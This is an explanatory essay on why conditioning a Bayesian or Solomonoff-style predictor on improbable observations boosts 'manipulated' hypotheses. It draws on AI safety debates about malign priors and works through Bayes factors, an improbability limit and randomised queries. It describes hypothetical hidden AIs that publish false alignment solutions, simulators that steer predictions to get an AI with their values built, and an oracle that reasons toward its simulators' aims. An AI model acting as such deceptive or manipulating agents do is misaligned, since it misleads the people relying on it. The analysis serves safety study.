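# Why conditioning a predictor on improbable observations amplifies manipulated hypotheses

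## Predictors, hypotheses and the questions put to them

In statistics and machine learning, a predictor is a rule that takes the observations made so far and returns probabilities for the next one. A weather service uses one to put the chance of rain tomorrow at 30%, and a phone keyboard uses one to suggest the next word. A user can also give a predictor an observation that nobody has made and see what would probably follow it. Statisticians call this conditioning on the observation. In 2022 a few AI safety researchers began to study how people might use very powerful predictors in this way to do useful work, and they soon began to worry about the predictions that would result from conditioning on a very improbable observation. Both the plan and the worry depend on how a predictor weighs competing hypotheses about where its data come from.

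### Weighing hypotheses

A Bayesian predictor contains many hypotheses, each of them a complete recipe for giving probabilities to observations. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, writes such a predictor as a weighted sum:

P(next | past) = Σ wᵢ(past) · Pᵢ(next | past)

Here Pᵢ is the forecast of hypothesis i, and wᵢ is its weight given the data so far. After each observation, the weights shift towards the hypotheses that gave it a high probability.

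Suppose a commuter reaches her bus stop and wants to know whether a bus will come within ten minutes. The service runs normally on nine mornings in ten, and on those mornings a bus comes in time with probability 90%. On the other one in ten, the company has cancelled the service without notice and no bus comes. Before she observes anything, her two hypotheses, normal service and cancellation, have probabilities of 9/10 and 1/10, called prior probabilities. She should therefore put the chance of a bus in time at 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

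Then she sees that nobody else is waiting. The stop is empty on one normal morning in ten, but on nine cancelled mornings in ten, because the other regulars have checked their phones. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for normal service and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for cancellation, and then rescales the results to add up to one. The posterior probability of each hypothesis, meaning its weight after the observation, is therefore one half. This change in weights lowers the chance of a bus to 45%, although the forecast under each hypothesis stays the same.

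Odds, the ratio of one hypothesis's probability to another's, are often easier to work with. The odds of cancellation against normal service went from 1:9 to 1:1 because an empty stop is nine times as probable when service is cancelled as when it is normal.

The surprise of an observation under a given hypothesis is the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability, measured in bits. Ten heads in a row from a fair coin have probability 1/1,024, so their surprise is 10 bits. Twenty bits correspond to about one chance in a million, and thirty to about one in a billion. How surprising an observation is depends on the hypothesis. The surprise of the empty bus stop is 3.3 bits if the service is normal, but only 0.15 bits if the company has cancelled it.

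Most predictors are also built to keep surprise low, which in machine learning is called log loss. Mixtures do well by this measure because, as Sterkenburg shows in a short proof, a mixture's total surprise on any sequence of data exceeds that of any hypothesis inside it by at most the surprise of that hypothesis's prior weight. If the best hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture's total surprise is at most ten bits higher than that hypothesis's, however long the sequence is.

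A second guarantee concerns the intended hypothesis, which is the one that describes how the data really arise and that users want their predictions to be based on. If the intended hypothesis has any prior weight, the mixture's predictions converge to that hypothesis's predictions with probability one. This convergence happens in the long run, on data that the real process keeps producing. The guarantee does not cover the first prediction after an observation that a user has made up, which is the prediction that matters in what follows.

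### The Solomonoff prior

The commuter could take her priors from experience, but a predictor meant for every kind of data needs another source. The best-known proposal goes back to the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1964. It takes as hypotheses all the computer programs that could generate the data, including programs that use random numbers, and gives more weight to the shorter ones. In the usual version, the weight of a hypothesis is roughly 2 to the power −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that takes 50 more bits to write down starts 50 bits behind and catches up only if the data are at least 50 bits less surprising under it. Because the hypotheses cover everything a computer could generate, they include programs that describe entire worlds with agents in them, so some rather strange hypotheses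 get some weight.

No program can compute this predictor's predictions. Sterkenburg also objects that program lengths depend on the programming language, and that the choice of language can change the probability of a particular sequence by any factor. He doubts that the preference for short programs contributes much to good prediction, since the proofs need only that every hypothesis in the class gets some weight. The Solomonoff prior is used here as an idealisation, because its definition specifies exactly what is in the mixture.

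The idealisation has some bearing on language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next piece of text. Li and Teng (2026) explain the connection in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. If each training text came from a source picked at random according to some prior, a sufficiently flexible model that reached the lowest possible log loss would give exactly the predictions of the Bayesian mixture, with each source weighted by its prior and by its fit to the text so far. Real models only come near the minimum, and Li and Teng prove that even when the average loss is only slightly above it, errors can be large on sources that have little prior weight. The mixture is therefore the target of training, but how closely any actual model resembles it on unusual inputs is an empirical matter.

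### Getting research out of a predictor

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. A pure predictor looks attractive for this purpose because prediction doesn't require it to have goals. Researchers are still developing the idea. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that approximates the Bayesian posterior and whose training never rewards it for the effects its answers have on the world. They expect it to be useful for forecasting, generating hypotheses and scientific work more generally.

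A predictor continues the text it is given rather than following instructions, so anyone who wants a piece of research from it must supply a context in which that research is the likely continuation. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, tried this on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model of the time. When they supplied only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the continuation began with an explanation that no single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of what most documents under that heading would contain. When they presented the same heading as a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, the continuation claimed to offer a full solution. As they point out, this was only a prediction of an article that *claims* to solve the problem.

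Lucassen and Hubinger (2022) describe a fuller version in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*. The user writes fake press statements, news stories and research papers from a world in which everyone has agreed to work on alignment, adds the title of a survey of the following decade's research, and lets the model write the survey. If the forecast is good enough, people in the real world can copy the results. Lucassen and Hubinger add that the imagined world has to be unlikely, because a probable one yields roughly the research that the real world was going to produce anyway.

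The boldest example comes from Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), which proposes giving the predictor the following history. In the year 2000, humanity bans research into machine learning capabilities, makes chips with more than 10,000 transistors controlled substances, and puts software that performs optimisation under the kind of oversight that aircraft software has. It also starts to spend 2% of world GDP on the alignment problem. This arrangement lasts two thousand years, and although some people break the ban, nobody builds a system with human-level abilities. In the year 4000, researchers announce that they have solved the problem and produce a textbook with proofs. Over the next hundred years, their successors build proof-checking machines under strict supervision and use them to verify the book, while researchers who had no part in writing it read it and find it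 correct. The history ends with the line "The contents of the textbook are:", and the predictor fills in the rest.

The ban is meant to keep dangerous AI out of the imagined world, the two millennia to give human researchers time to finish, and the century of checking to exclude a textbook that merely looks right. As a further safeguard, Jermyn suggested drawing several textbooks from slightly different histories and comparing them. He acknowledged that such a prompt specifies "an improbable world", because nobody knows how to describe a probable one in any detail. By 2022, the year 2000 had passed without a ban, so a predictor with an ordinary knowledge of history would have to treat the prompt's first sentence as close to impossible. In a follow-up, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, Jermyn accepted that no real predictor would be perfect and asked what would remain of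 the plan if users could not condition on worlds too different from their own.

### Supposing an observation and supposing a fact

Jermyn wrote his history as a list of facts, but the kind of predictor he had in mind has only ever received observations. Hubinger and colleagues base their account of conditioning on this difference. They start from an example in earlier work by Paul Christiano and others, in which a camera points at a diamond in a vault and a predictor forecasts the camera's images. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a suitable screen in front of the lens, the images do not change. A forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond can therefore be correct even if the diamond is gone.

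In their model, the predictor has a set of hidden states that represent parts of the world, and a description of how the camera turns some of those states into images. To condition on an image, the predictor infers which hidden states most likely produced it, then uses those states to compute the images that follow. The same scheme covers language models if "camera" is defined broadly enough to include the entire process by which events in the world lead to text on the internet and that text is collected and filtered into training data.

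An observation conditional, in their terms, is a query that supposes something was observed, such as a camera showing a diamond. A user would often prefer to suppose the fact that there is a diamond in the vault, but this sort of predictor can condition only on observations. Jermyn made the same distinction when readers questioned him. He replied that it was fair to condition on newspapers reporting that a laboratory had solved alignment, or on what a camera ten kilometres above New York would photograph, but he did not see how anyone could condition on the laboratory actually having solved it. His own textbook prompt would therefore have to be restated as observations of newspapers, scanned pages and proof checkers' printouts before a predictor could use it.

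That translation is imperfect. One reader observed that a newspaper report of a solution is also consistent with a world in which the laboratory is mistaken, and Jermyn agreed. He had already described a worse case in the post itself, in which he imagined conditioning on the news that a researcher called Alice had solved 47 open problems, with confirmation from three machine proof checkers and seven respected mathematicians and scientists. Alice might be an AI that had taken over the world and manipulated the checkers and the experts to produce this news. He suggested asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them independently, which helps with proofs but not with claims that are harder to check.

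The design by Bengio and colleagues is meant to supply the missing input. It labels most training material as claims ("someone asserted x") and has a separate wording for x itself, so that a user can ask about the fact directly. They give requirements for this labelling but not yet an algorithm. Their safety argument also takes the Bayesian posterior as its standard of good behaviour, and they leave open whether the posterior itself would reflect the relevant dangers. A predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still give bad answers if the posterior favoured a bad explanation.

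Better information about the world can lead a predictor to infer a stranger cause for an observation, because it makes the ordinary causes improbable. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a user conditions on the observation that Evan Hubinger moves away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A predictor with little information about him may infer that he is going home to his family. A predictor with the information that he grew up there cannot use that explanation, and if it can also rule out the other ordinary reasons, it may infer that there has been an earthquake. Its next predictions will then describe a city after an earthquake, although the user never mentioned one.

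The strange cause that worries these researchers is an agent that shapes the data to influence the people who use the predictor. Hypotheses that include such an agent are called manipulated, and they have very little weight in everyday use. When a user conditions on something extremely improbable, the intended hypothesis loses most of its weight, but a manipulated hypothesis loses hardly any if its agent foresaw the question and arranged for that observation. The predictor may then return the textbook that the agent wants readers to have, even if the predictor makes no reasoning errors.

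## Where manipulated hypotheses get their weight

How much a manipulated hypothesis can affect a prediction depends on its prior weight and its matching probability. The prior weight is the hypothesis's probability before the predictor takes the query into account. The matching probability is the probability of the exact observation the user conditions on, if the hypothesis is true. The predictor multiplies the two and compares the result with the same product for the intended hypothesis.

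Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of one in a million to a hidden AI publishing research papers to mislead people, and a probability of one in a thousand to such an AI, if it exists, publishing the particular paper in the query. The joint probability is one in a billion. This matters little if the intended hypothesis makes the paper fairly likely, but a great deal if it makes the paper almost impossible.

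The matching probability depends mostly on whether the agent anticipated the query. If it guessed what users would ask, it can arrange for that observation; otherwise it can match the query only by accident. Researchers have described how such agents might exist either inside the world the predictor is modelling or outside it.

### An AI inside the predicted world

Hubinger and colleagues consider a user who conditions on seeing a full solution to the alignment problem one year from now. Human researchers are unlikely to find one by then, but a deceptive AI is also unlikely to have appeared and published a false solution to manipulate the people who query the predictor. A good predictor has to compare the probabilities of these two explanations, and the false solution may be more likely. They compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game was most likely played by exceptional humans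 in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022.

The AI's task is easy, they argue, because it only has to publish a text that would mislead people if a predictor showed it to them before it was published. Not every misaligned AI would bother, but the danger exists as long as some would and the predictor has learned this. The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent. It would get many details of the AI's text wrong, but its best guess could still do harm, just as it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was trying hard to write what a hostile superintelligence would write. The training data doesn't have to include an example of such an AI, because a predictor that has learned that one is possible will give it some probability.

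Some harmful texts would be written for people other than the predictor's users. An AI might publish a false solution to alignment to win the trust of people in its own time, and a predictor may pass that text on to readers years earlier. Such an AI does not need to reason about predictors, and its text has a fair chance of matching the query because the AI would want to publish a convincing alignment solution anyway.

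The prior weight from this source is a forecast about AI, so people can debate it using ordinary evidence. Hubinger and colleagues expect the weight to grow with the date of the predicted world, since the future probably contains more powerful AIs than the present. They conclude that predicting the future is fairly safe if misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist then, but very dangerous if they are likely to exist. Without further precautions, the method would work only if things were going to turn out well anyway. Asking about the present instead does not solve the problem, because a full solution appearing today would be so surprising that a hostile AI already at work might be the best explanation.

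### Simulators outside the predicted world

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a stranger source of manipulation. Some worlds in the Solomonoff prior may have inhabitants who realise that their universe is a hypothesis in someone else's predictor. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument with examples and rough numbers.

Xu asks which program would best predict what a certain person types next. It could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and report what the person types in their simulation. The Solomonoff prior depends on a program's length, not its running time, so it doesn't penalize this last program for the extra computation. If the other universe has simpler laws than ours, that program could be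 the shortest.

As an analogy, Xu invents an awkward version of the programming language Python in which the programmer has to type every letter ten times. Python has a command that runs quoted text as ordinary code, and the quoted text is exempt from the rule. The shortest way to write almost any program in the awkward language is therefore to quote an ordinary program and run it, but the quoted program would lack any safety features of the awkward language. Similarly, the shortest description of our data might involve describing a universe whose inhabitants have their own aims.

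Those inhabitants matter only if they can affect the program's output. A program that simulates a universe also needs a rule for turning events in that universe into output bits. Xu's example is a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. Humans could move iron to write any message they liked into the predictions of anyone using this program as a hypothesis. That rule is too complicated to have much weight, so the simulators would work out which rules are simplest and try to control the events that those rules pick out, perhaps many of them at once.

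Next, they would look for places in other universes where someone is about to base an important decision on a predictor of this kind. They would simulate the data this predictor has received and write it out bit by bit until the important question comes, when they can write something else.

The simulators gain influence over a universe they cannot otherwise reach. Xu's example of a decision worth manipulating is the choice of which program to write and run next. If the simulators' answer leads people to build an AI with the simulators' values, that AI can then use the resources of the people's universe on the simulators' behalf.

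Until they manipulate a prediction, the simulators must reproduce the data exactly, since the predictor shifts weight away from any hypothesis that does worse than its rivals. If the intended hypothesis assigns each observed bit a probability of 100%, a hypothesis that assigns 99% falls behind by about 14.5 bits over a thousand bits of data, which cuts its relative odds by a factor of about 23,000. One wrong prediction eliminates a deterministic hypothesis. A simulation that reproduces the data perfectly loses no weight relative to the intended hypothesis, so no amount of past data can distinguish the two.

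Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly for a long time and then switches need not be longer than one which never switches, and so need not have less weight. The program contains only the laws and starting state of a universe. The agents who evolve there reason their way to the plan of predicting well first and interfering later, so nobody has to write the switch into the program.

Hubinger and colleagues call the resulting danger anthropic capture, because the predictor comes to believe that its own observations come from a simulation. They say the predictor might give this belief a high probability from the start, for instance because it expects a future AI to run many simulations of it, or an unlikely query might raise an initially low probability. Suppose a user conditions on a truly random number generator having produced one particular 30-bit number. In the real world the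 chance of this is about one in a billion, but whoever runs a simulation can set the number. They add that describing the imagined world more carefully does not help, because anything a user can describe could also happen in a simulation.

### One camera or any data stream

Whether simulators get any weight depends on what the predictor is modeling. For example, a museum might display a copy of a roof thermometer's readings on a screen. A predictor that models this particular thermometer predicts tomorrow's temperature on the roof. A predictor that models any process that could have produced the readings so far must also give weight to the possibility that its data comes from the museum's screen, and that the curator may change tomorrow's number. The two predictors agree on all past data but can differ on the next reading.

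Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of predictor by how they represent their cameras, using "camera" broadly enough to include a language model's data collection. The first kind has a specific physical model of how its cameras observe the world. Some details may be uncertain, but it considers only recording processes that exist in the world today. If that model is right, the predictor should never forecast the output of a simulated camera elsewhere, because that is a different camera. The second kind infers the nature of its cameras from the data, so it considers the possibility that they are simulated. Solomonoff induction works this way.

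A fixed camera does not protect against an AI inside the predicted world. If that AI publishes a false textbook on the real internet, a predictor that models its data collection as an entirely physical process should still predict that the textbook will appear in its data.

It is unclear which kind of predictor training would produce. Considering simulations does not help a model predict its training data, so a model might not spend any capacity on them. Hubinger and colleagues hope for this but do not rely on it. If the model has learned a very general procedure for searching through explanations, it will find the simulation hypothesis even if that hypothesis was not useful in training. They want to ensure that training yields a predictor with a fixed camera, and they expect that checking this would require looking inside the model.

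### The case for a large weight

For a predictor that considers any data stream, we next need to estimate how probable the simulators are. Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, to estimate how many bytes it takes to describe a universe with intelligent life. Programmers who compete to write short code have written the rule in about four bytes of information. Xu adds eight bytes for a starting pattern and two for an instruction about which cell to read, rounds the total up to 16 bytes, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

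The eight-byte figure is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu's evidence includes a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game, but a self-copying pattern is far simpler than a civilisation that can simulate other universes. Even the upper end of the range, a thousand bytes for a universe with life in it, is small compared with the data. Xu guesses that the observations leading up to an important decision contain at least a megabyte of information that every surviving hypothesis has to account for. A thousand bytes would be at most a thousandth of that, so the comparison depends mostly on which hypothesis can account for the rest in fewer bytes.

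The simulators may have an advantage, called the anthropic update, in specifying where the data come from. The intended hypothesis must describe our universe and then pick out the source of the data from all the places where something could be recorded. Simulators can concentrate on the predictors they care about, which are those that make important decisions and give the simulators' universe a high weight. Xu estimates that one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everything else, the simulators could give the remaining cases a billion to a trillion times more probability, an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

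Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) explains why this advantage exists. Wyeth originally rejected the argument because he thought the Solomonoff prior handles evidence correctly. If it implied that it was probably in a simulation, its users ought to conclude the same, and nobody would be deceiving anyone. He changed his mind, at least in part, because Solomonoff induction has no built-in expectation that a computer is running it. At the start, its data could come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust. It therefore assigns a low initial probability to the data coming from a sensor connected to a reasoning machine on an inhabited planet, which a person would take for granted. The simulation hypothesis accounts for this improbable observation because simulators have no reason to imitate a dust cloud.

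Wyeth also quotes a calculation by Wei Dai, another participant in the debate. Call our universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria, and suppose that they have the same laws of physics and differ only in how they began. With K for description length, as before, the two hypotheses cost:

Real Predictoria: K(laws) + K(its starting state, given the laws) + K(location of the planet)

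Simulated Predictoria: K(laws) + K(Adversaria's starting state, given the laws) + K(location of the simulation)

The second line has no terms for the simulators' technology and plans, because these develop from the starting state without further description. If the corresponding terms are about equal, one simulation has about as much weight as the real planet. A civilisation that has spread through its universe might run a trillion simulations, which together would then have about a trillion times as much weight as the real planet.

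David Matolcsi (2024) makes the argument without the Solomonoff prior in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*. He imagines that humanity must either go to war with its neighbours or accept their territorial demands, and asks an honest, superintelligent oracle which choice the president is more likely to approve of ten years later. Ordinary calculation favours war, but the oracle reasons that simulating only an oracle and its observations takes little compute, that some civilisation may have run millions of these simulations for each real decision of this importance, and that it is therefore probably in one. It then works out what the simulators want. If their values resemble the neighbours' values more than ours, they will show a satisfied president only to an oracle that recommends giving in, so the oracle honestly predicts that the president is more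 likely to approve of giving in.

In this version, the number of simulations replaces the simplicity of the simulators' universe. Matolcsi believes that the two arguments are otherwise the same, and that the Solomonoff prior is needed only because copies in an infinite universe can't be counted without a rule for weighting them. He thinks the main mistake is asking for probabilities at all. A decision about the border matters far more in the real universe than in a brief simulation, so people should weight each possibility by how much depends on it. An oracle that reports only probabilities omits this weighting.

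### The case for a small weight

Matolcsi nevertheless concedes that probably none of this matters in the real world in the intermediate term, and others doubt that the argument works even in theory. An early critic of Christiano attacked the step in which simulators control the output. In the formal definition, a program has a working memory, which would contain the universe and its inhabitants, and a separate output that it can write but never read. The critic argued that the inhabitants cannot tell which events in their universe become output. They also cannot tell whether a given event produces a 0 or a 1, because for every program that writes one there is an equally short program that writes the other. If they suspect that someone is using their universe to make predictions, they can infer only that the output has been right so far. They would do best to carry on as before, because the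 first wrong bit would make their universe useless for prediction and might end the simulation.

Christiano replied that the inhabitants never need to learn whether they have succeeded. They can ignore the output rules they cannot affect and write their message in many places at once, using a tiny share of the resources of a civilisation that size. He also pointed out that the intended hypothesis has the same difficulty, because it too needs a rule for reading data out of a universe, and the people who built the camera knew nothing about the program that generates their universe. As an illustration, he supposed that a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of all output rules record one particular camera on Earth, while 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ record the most energetic events in the universe. A civilisation able to control such events would have a 400-bit advantage. He had no way of measuring these fractions.

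The same critic's second objection was that a short program could gain the same advantage by directly picking out the data streams that matter to decision-makers, without any agents who might later interfere. The critic put this program at 30 bits. For the simulators, the critic's first estimates were 18 bits for life to evolve, 18 for the output not to have started before then, 40 for the inhabitants to guess how to control it, 15 for them to decide to imitate important data and 5 for them to interfere at the end. On these estimates, the simulators need 96 bits, 66 more than the harmless program, which therefore outweighs them by a factor of nearly 10²⁰. The critic gave wide ranges for all of these figures, including 18 to 150 bits for guessing how to control the output.

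Christiano disagreed. He expected that a rule for finding signals left deliberately by an advanced civilisation would almost always be simpler than a rule for finding important decisions. The last two of the critic's steps together imply that only one civilisation in a million tries to influence predictors, which he considered surprisingly pessimistic but not indefensible. Both sides based their numbers on judgement.

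Another objection is that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so agents inside a program cannot run it or simulate anyone who does. At best, they can simulate people who use a practical approximation, which has to favor programs that give answers quickly. The agents' own program is extremely slow, because it must simulate galaxies and billions of years of evolution before it outputs anything. They would therefore have no influence over the practical predictors they can study, and would influence only a predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior itself, which they cannot study.

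Defenders answer that manipulation does not require a complete model of the victim. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how the officials decide whom to trust, and exploit this. The objection still seems to limit the argument for real systems, which have fixed computing time. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one reader recommended a version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs below a certain length and running time, and noted that a bound similar to the usual one on total prediction errors still holds. Another replied that such a limit would usually exclude our own universe too, because simulating it takes far too long, so the competition would be among shortcuts. One of those shortcuts might be a reasoner with goals. An error bound doesn't rule this out, because one false prediction at the right moment adds very little to the total.

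One objection is that simulators could instead use the computing power needed to study other universes for things they value at home. Another is that simulators with opposite aims might cancel one another out. Xu replies that a single simple universe may dominate any given decision, and that a hundred equally strong rivals could each act with a probability of 1%, so that each gets a hundredth of the influence without competing.

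Wyeth lists the remaining requirements. Adversaria has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have a lot of spare computing power, and contain inhabitants who care strongly about universes they will never see. They may also have to coordinate with other simulators they can hardly reason about. Predictoria has to be computable and able to work out what Adversaria wants. Wyeth adds that every important moment that passes without interference is evidence against simulators who interfere, although Wei Dai's simulators can avoid this by abandoning a simulation after interfering and starting a new one from the undisturbed data. Wyeth concludes that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed", but guesses that the prior is probably not manipulated in practice.

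### How uncertain the weight is

The participants' estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. Christiano thought it plausible that the hypotheses containing simulators have a combined weight of more than one in a million or one in a billion, once someone uses the predictor for anything interesting. The critic's 96 bits correspond to about one in 10²⁹. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Christiano's already assumes an interesting use, but no adjustment for this difference has reconciled them. Wei Dai's calculation suggests that simulations outweigh the real world even before anyone asks an unusual question.

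More careful counting might not settle the matter, even for the idealised predictor. Program lengths depend on the programming language, so, as Xu points out, the same hypothesis can have far more weight in one version of the Solomonoff prior than in another. A change of language could make the description of Adversaria short or long. For a trained predictor, the weight also depends on what it has learned to treat as its camera, and could be zero if that includes only the real one. If it includes any data stream, the published estimates range from Wei Dai's, in which simulations outweigh the real planet by a factor of a trillion, to the critic's, in which a harmless program outweighs the simulators by a factor of nearly 10²⁰.

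## How an improbable observation shifts the odds

The prior weight of a manipulated hypothesis is very uncertain, but Bayes' rule fixes exactly how much a query changes it. Write M for the manipulated hypothesis, I for the intended one and c for the observation that the user supposes. Dividing the posterior probability of M by that of I cancels the rescaling in Bayes' rule and leaves

P(M | c) / P(I | c) = [P(M) / P(I)] × (q / p)

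Here q is the matching probability, P(c | M), and p is the probability of the same observation under the intended hypothesis, P(c | I). The amplification factor is q/p, which statisticians call a Bayes factor. Multiplying the ratio of prior probabilities by it gives the ratio of posterior probabilities, as *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2011) explains. The amplification factor was nine at the commuter's empty bus stop.

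Observing c shifts the log-odds toward the manipulated hypothesis by the surprise of c under the intended hypothesis minus its surprise under the manipulated one. If c has 30 bits of surprise under the intended hypothesis and 5 under the manipulated one, the shift is 25 bits, which multiplies the odds by about 33 million.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* sets q to 1 in this calculation, assuming that a hidden AI can anticipate what users will ask for and bring it about. A condition with natural probability x then multiplies the odds of a hidden AI by 1/x. The results below use a prior weight of one in a million.

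| Probability of the observation under the intended hypothesis | Surprise | Amplification factor | Posterior odds, manipulated to intended | Posterior probability of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 100 | 1 to 10,000 | about 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits | 10,000 | 1 to 100 | about 1% |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 bits | 1 million | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 29.9 bits | 1 billion | 1,000 to 1 | about 99.9% |

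The last column is the chance that a single continuation drawn from the predictor comes from the manipulated hypothesis. This chance stays small over much of the range and then climbs quickly, from 1% to 99% as the observation becomes about 10,000 times less likely (a little over 13 bits). Someone who asks gradually stranger questions and finds nothing wrong with the answers may therefore be closer to getting a manipulated answer than they would guess from their results so far.

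### The improbability limit

The manipulated hypothesis is more likely than the intended one when p is below q × P(M)/P(I). The surprise at this threshold is the improbability limit. It equals the surprise of the prior weight plus the surprise of the observation under the manipulated hypothesis. For a prior weight of one in a million, the limit is 20 bits if the agent is certain to match the query and 30 bits if the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching it.

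Hubinger and colleagues state nearly the same rule in words. They write that a user who conditions on something less probable than the existence of a malign superintelligence should expect the output to come from that superintelligence. They add in a footnote that this assumes the matching probability is about one, and that if it is smaller, users can safely condition on less probable observations.

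Their rule is correct only if "probability" means probability under the intended hypothesis. The predictor's overall probability for the observation is P(c) = P(I) × p + P(M) × q, with a further term for every other hypothesis. If q is 1, this total cannot be less than P(M). In the last row of the table, the real world would produce the observation one time in a billion, but the predictor would assign it a probability of slightly more than one in a million, almost all of it from the manipulated hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that users who want predictions about the future could first ask the predictor how likely their condition is. This is a sensible precaution, but the answer includes the manipulated hypothesis's contribution and can make the condition look a thousand times more likely than it is.

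The overall probability is still useful, because it puts a ceiling on the danger. Bayes' rule gives P(M | c) = P(M) × q / P(c), and q is at most 1, so

P(M | c) ≤ P(M) / P(c)

This bound holds however well the agent foresees the query and however many other hypotheses there are. M can also stand for all manipulated hypotheses together, with P(M) as their total weight. If P(M) is one in a million and the predictor assigns the user's condition c a probability of one in a thousand, the chance of a manipulated answer is at most 0.1%. As P(c) falls towards P(M), the bound rises towards 100%, where it no longer rules anything out.

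Users may not know which side of the limit they are on, because that depends on the probabilities the predictor assigns. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a user who conditions on a nuclear war, since a war would set back AI development and leave the surviving researchers time to work. The user may think such a war fairly likely, but a predictor with a better model of international politics might assign it a far lower probability than it assigns to a hidden superintelligence. The query would then be dangerous for a reason the user could not see.

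When q is 1, the amplification factor is 1/p, and since p is never more than 1, no condition can reduce the odds of the manipulated hypothesis. For example, conditioning on a war or the loss of the world's chip factories makes it less likely that someone will build a dangerous AI later, but not that one already exists and can fake the news of either event. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the probability of such an AI existing today is a floor that no condition on the future can lower.

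### Improbability needs a rival that predicts better

A small p is harmless if q is equally small. Suppose a user conditions on the record of a thousand coin flips, written out in order. Any particular record has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under the intended hypothesis, far lower than in any row of the table. But an agent who doesn't know which record the user will write down cannot arrange for it, so the manipulated hypothesis also gives it a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The amplification factor is therefore 1, and the odds don't change despite the thousand bits of surprise.

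The exact wording of a ten-page news report is astronomically improbable, as are the names of the people in it and the order of its paragraphs, but most of these details are about as improbable under one hypothesis as under another. The details that shift the odds are those that an agent would have both a reason and the means to bring about. In a forged report that researchers have solved alignment, the claim itself is such a detail, but the typing errors are not, unless the agent knew about them in advance.

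The chess comparison by Hubinger and colleagues separates the two requirements, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that one human game in 100,000 reaches some exceptional standard, and that every game played by a strong enough computer does. If such computers played one in ten million recorded games in 1990, the odds that a game of this standard was a computer's were about 1 to 100. If they played one in ten in 2022, the odds were about 11,000 to 1. A human game was equally unlikely to reach this standard in both years, so the odds changed only because computer games had become more common.

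Not every observation can raise the probability of malign superintelligence, because the posterior, averaged over everything that might be observed, equals the prior. If a brilliant textbook raises the probability of a hidden AI, the absence of one must lower it a little. Hubinger and colleagues sometimes overstate the effect, arguing that the posterior should always be higher than the prior, so that predictors will begin to forecast the outputs of malign superintelligences before any exist. Their argument does hold for the queries they have in mind, which ask for work beyond what people would probably produce.

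### Foreseeing a thousand queries

In any one world, an agent can make only one of several incompatible observations come true, so the matching probabilities of incompatible queries add up to at most 1. If users might ask any of 1,000 such queries, the matching probability averages at most 1/1,000. For queries with a natural probability of one in a billion, the amplification factor then falls from a billion to a million, and the posterior probability of manipulation falls from 99.9% to 50%.

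In the comments under *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn noted that the argument depended heavily on the assumption q = 1 and proposed a way to exploit this. Users could prepare ten strategies and pick one at random, so that an AI would have only a one-in-ten chance of guessing which. There might even be a thousand weather patterns that would each push the politics of the predicted world in a useful direction.

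James Lucassen, who co-wrote the post, doubted that this would gain anything and gave an example in which the user draws at random from four incompatible interventions, each with a natural probability of 1/4. The AI's chance of matching the draw is also 1/4, so the odds do not change. But the four cover every possible outcome, so the user could have had the same benefit without any condition. If each intervention instead has a natural probability of 1/8, the odds shift by a factor of 1/4 divided by 1/8, which is 2. Conditioning on "one of the four happens", an event with probability 1/2, also gives a factor of 2, so drawing the query at random shifts the odds just as much as asking for something less specific.

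Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before abandoning the tactic, and one is easy to give if the agent knows the list of queries. Suppose the queried events have natural probabilities p₁ to pₙ, with sum S. The agent can bring about each event with probability pᵢ/S, since these probabilities add up to 1. The amplification factor is then 1/S whichever query the users draw, which is the same as the factor for conditioning on one of the listed events happening. In the example with 1,000 queries, S is one in a million, which is why the answer matched the third row of the table. Jermyn concluded that users should choose the least specific condition that serves their purpose.

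Keeping the list secret from an agent can lower the matching probability further, but users have less secrecy than they might like. For example, Jermyn's prompt about a textbook from the year 4000 has been on the public internet since 2022, so it could have been in the training data of any AI trained on web pages.

Rewording a query does not help much either, because the limit applies only to observations that exclude one another. One well-made forgery could satisfy a query for a correct textbook on alignment, a query for news that such a textbook has appeared and a query for a favourable review of it. The limit also applies to simulators who run a separate simulation for every query, because each simulation can match its own query perfectly but has only part of the simulators' total weight.

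### Observations that occur and observations that users impose

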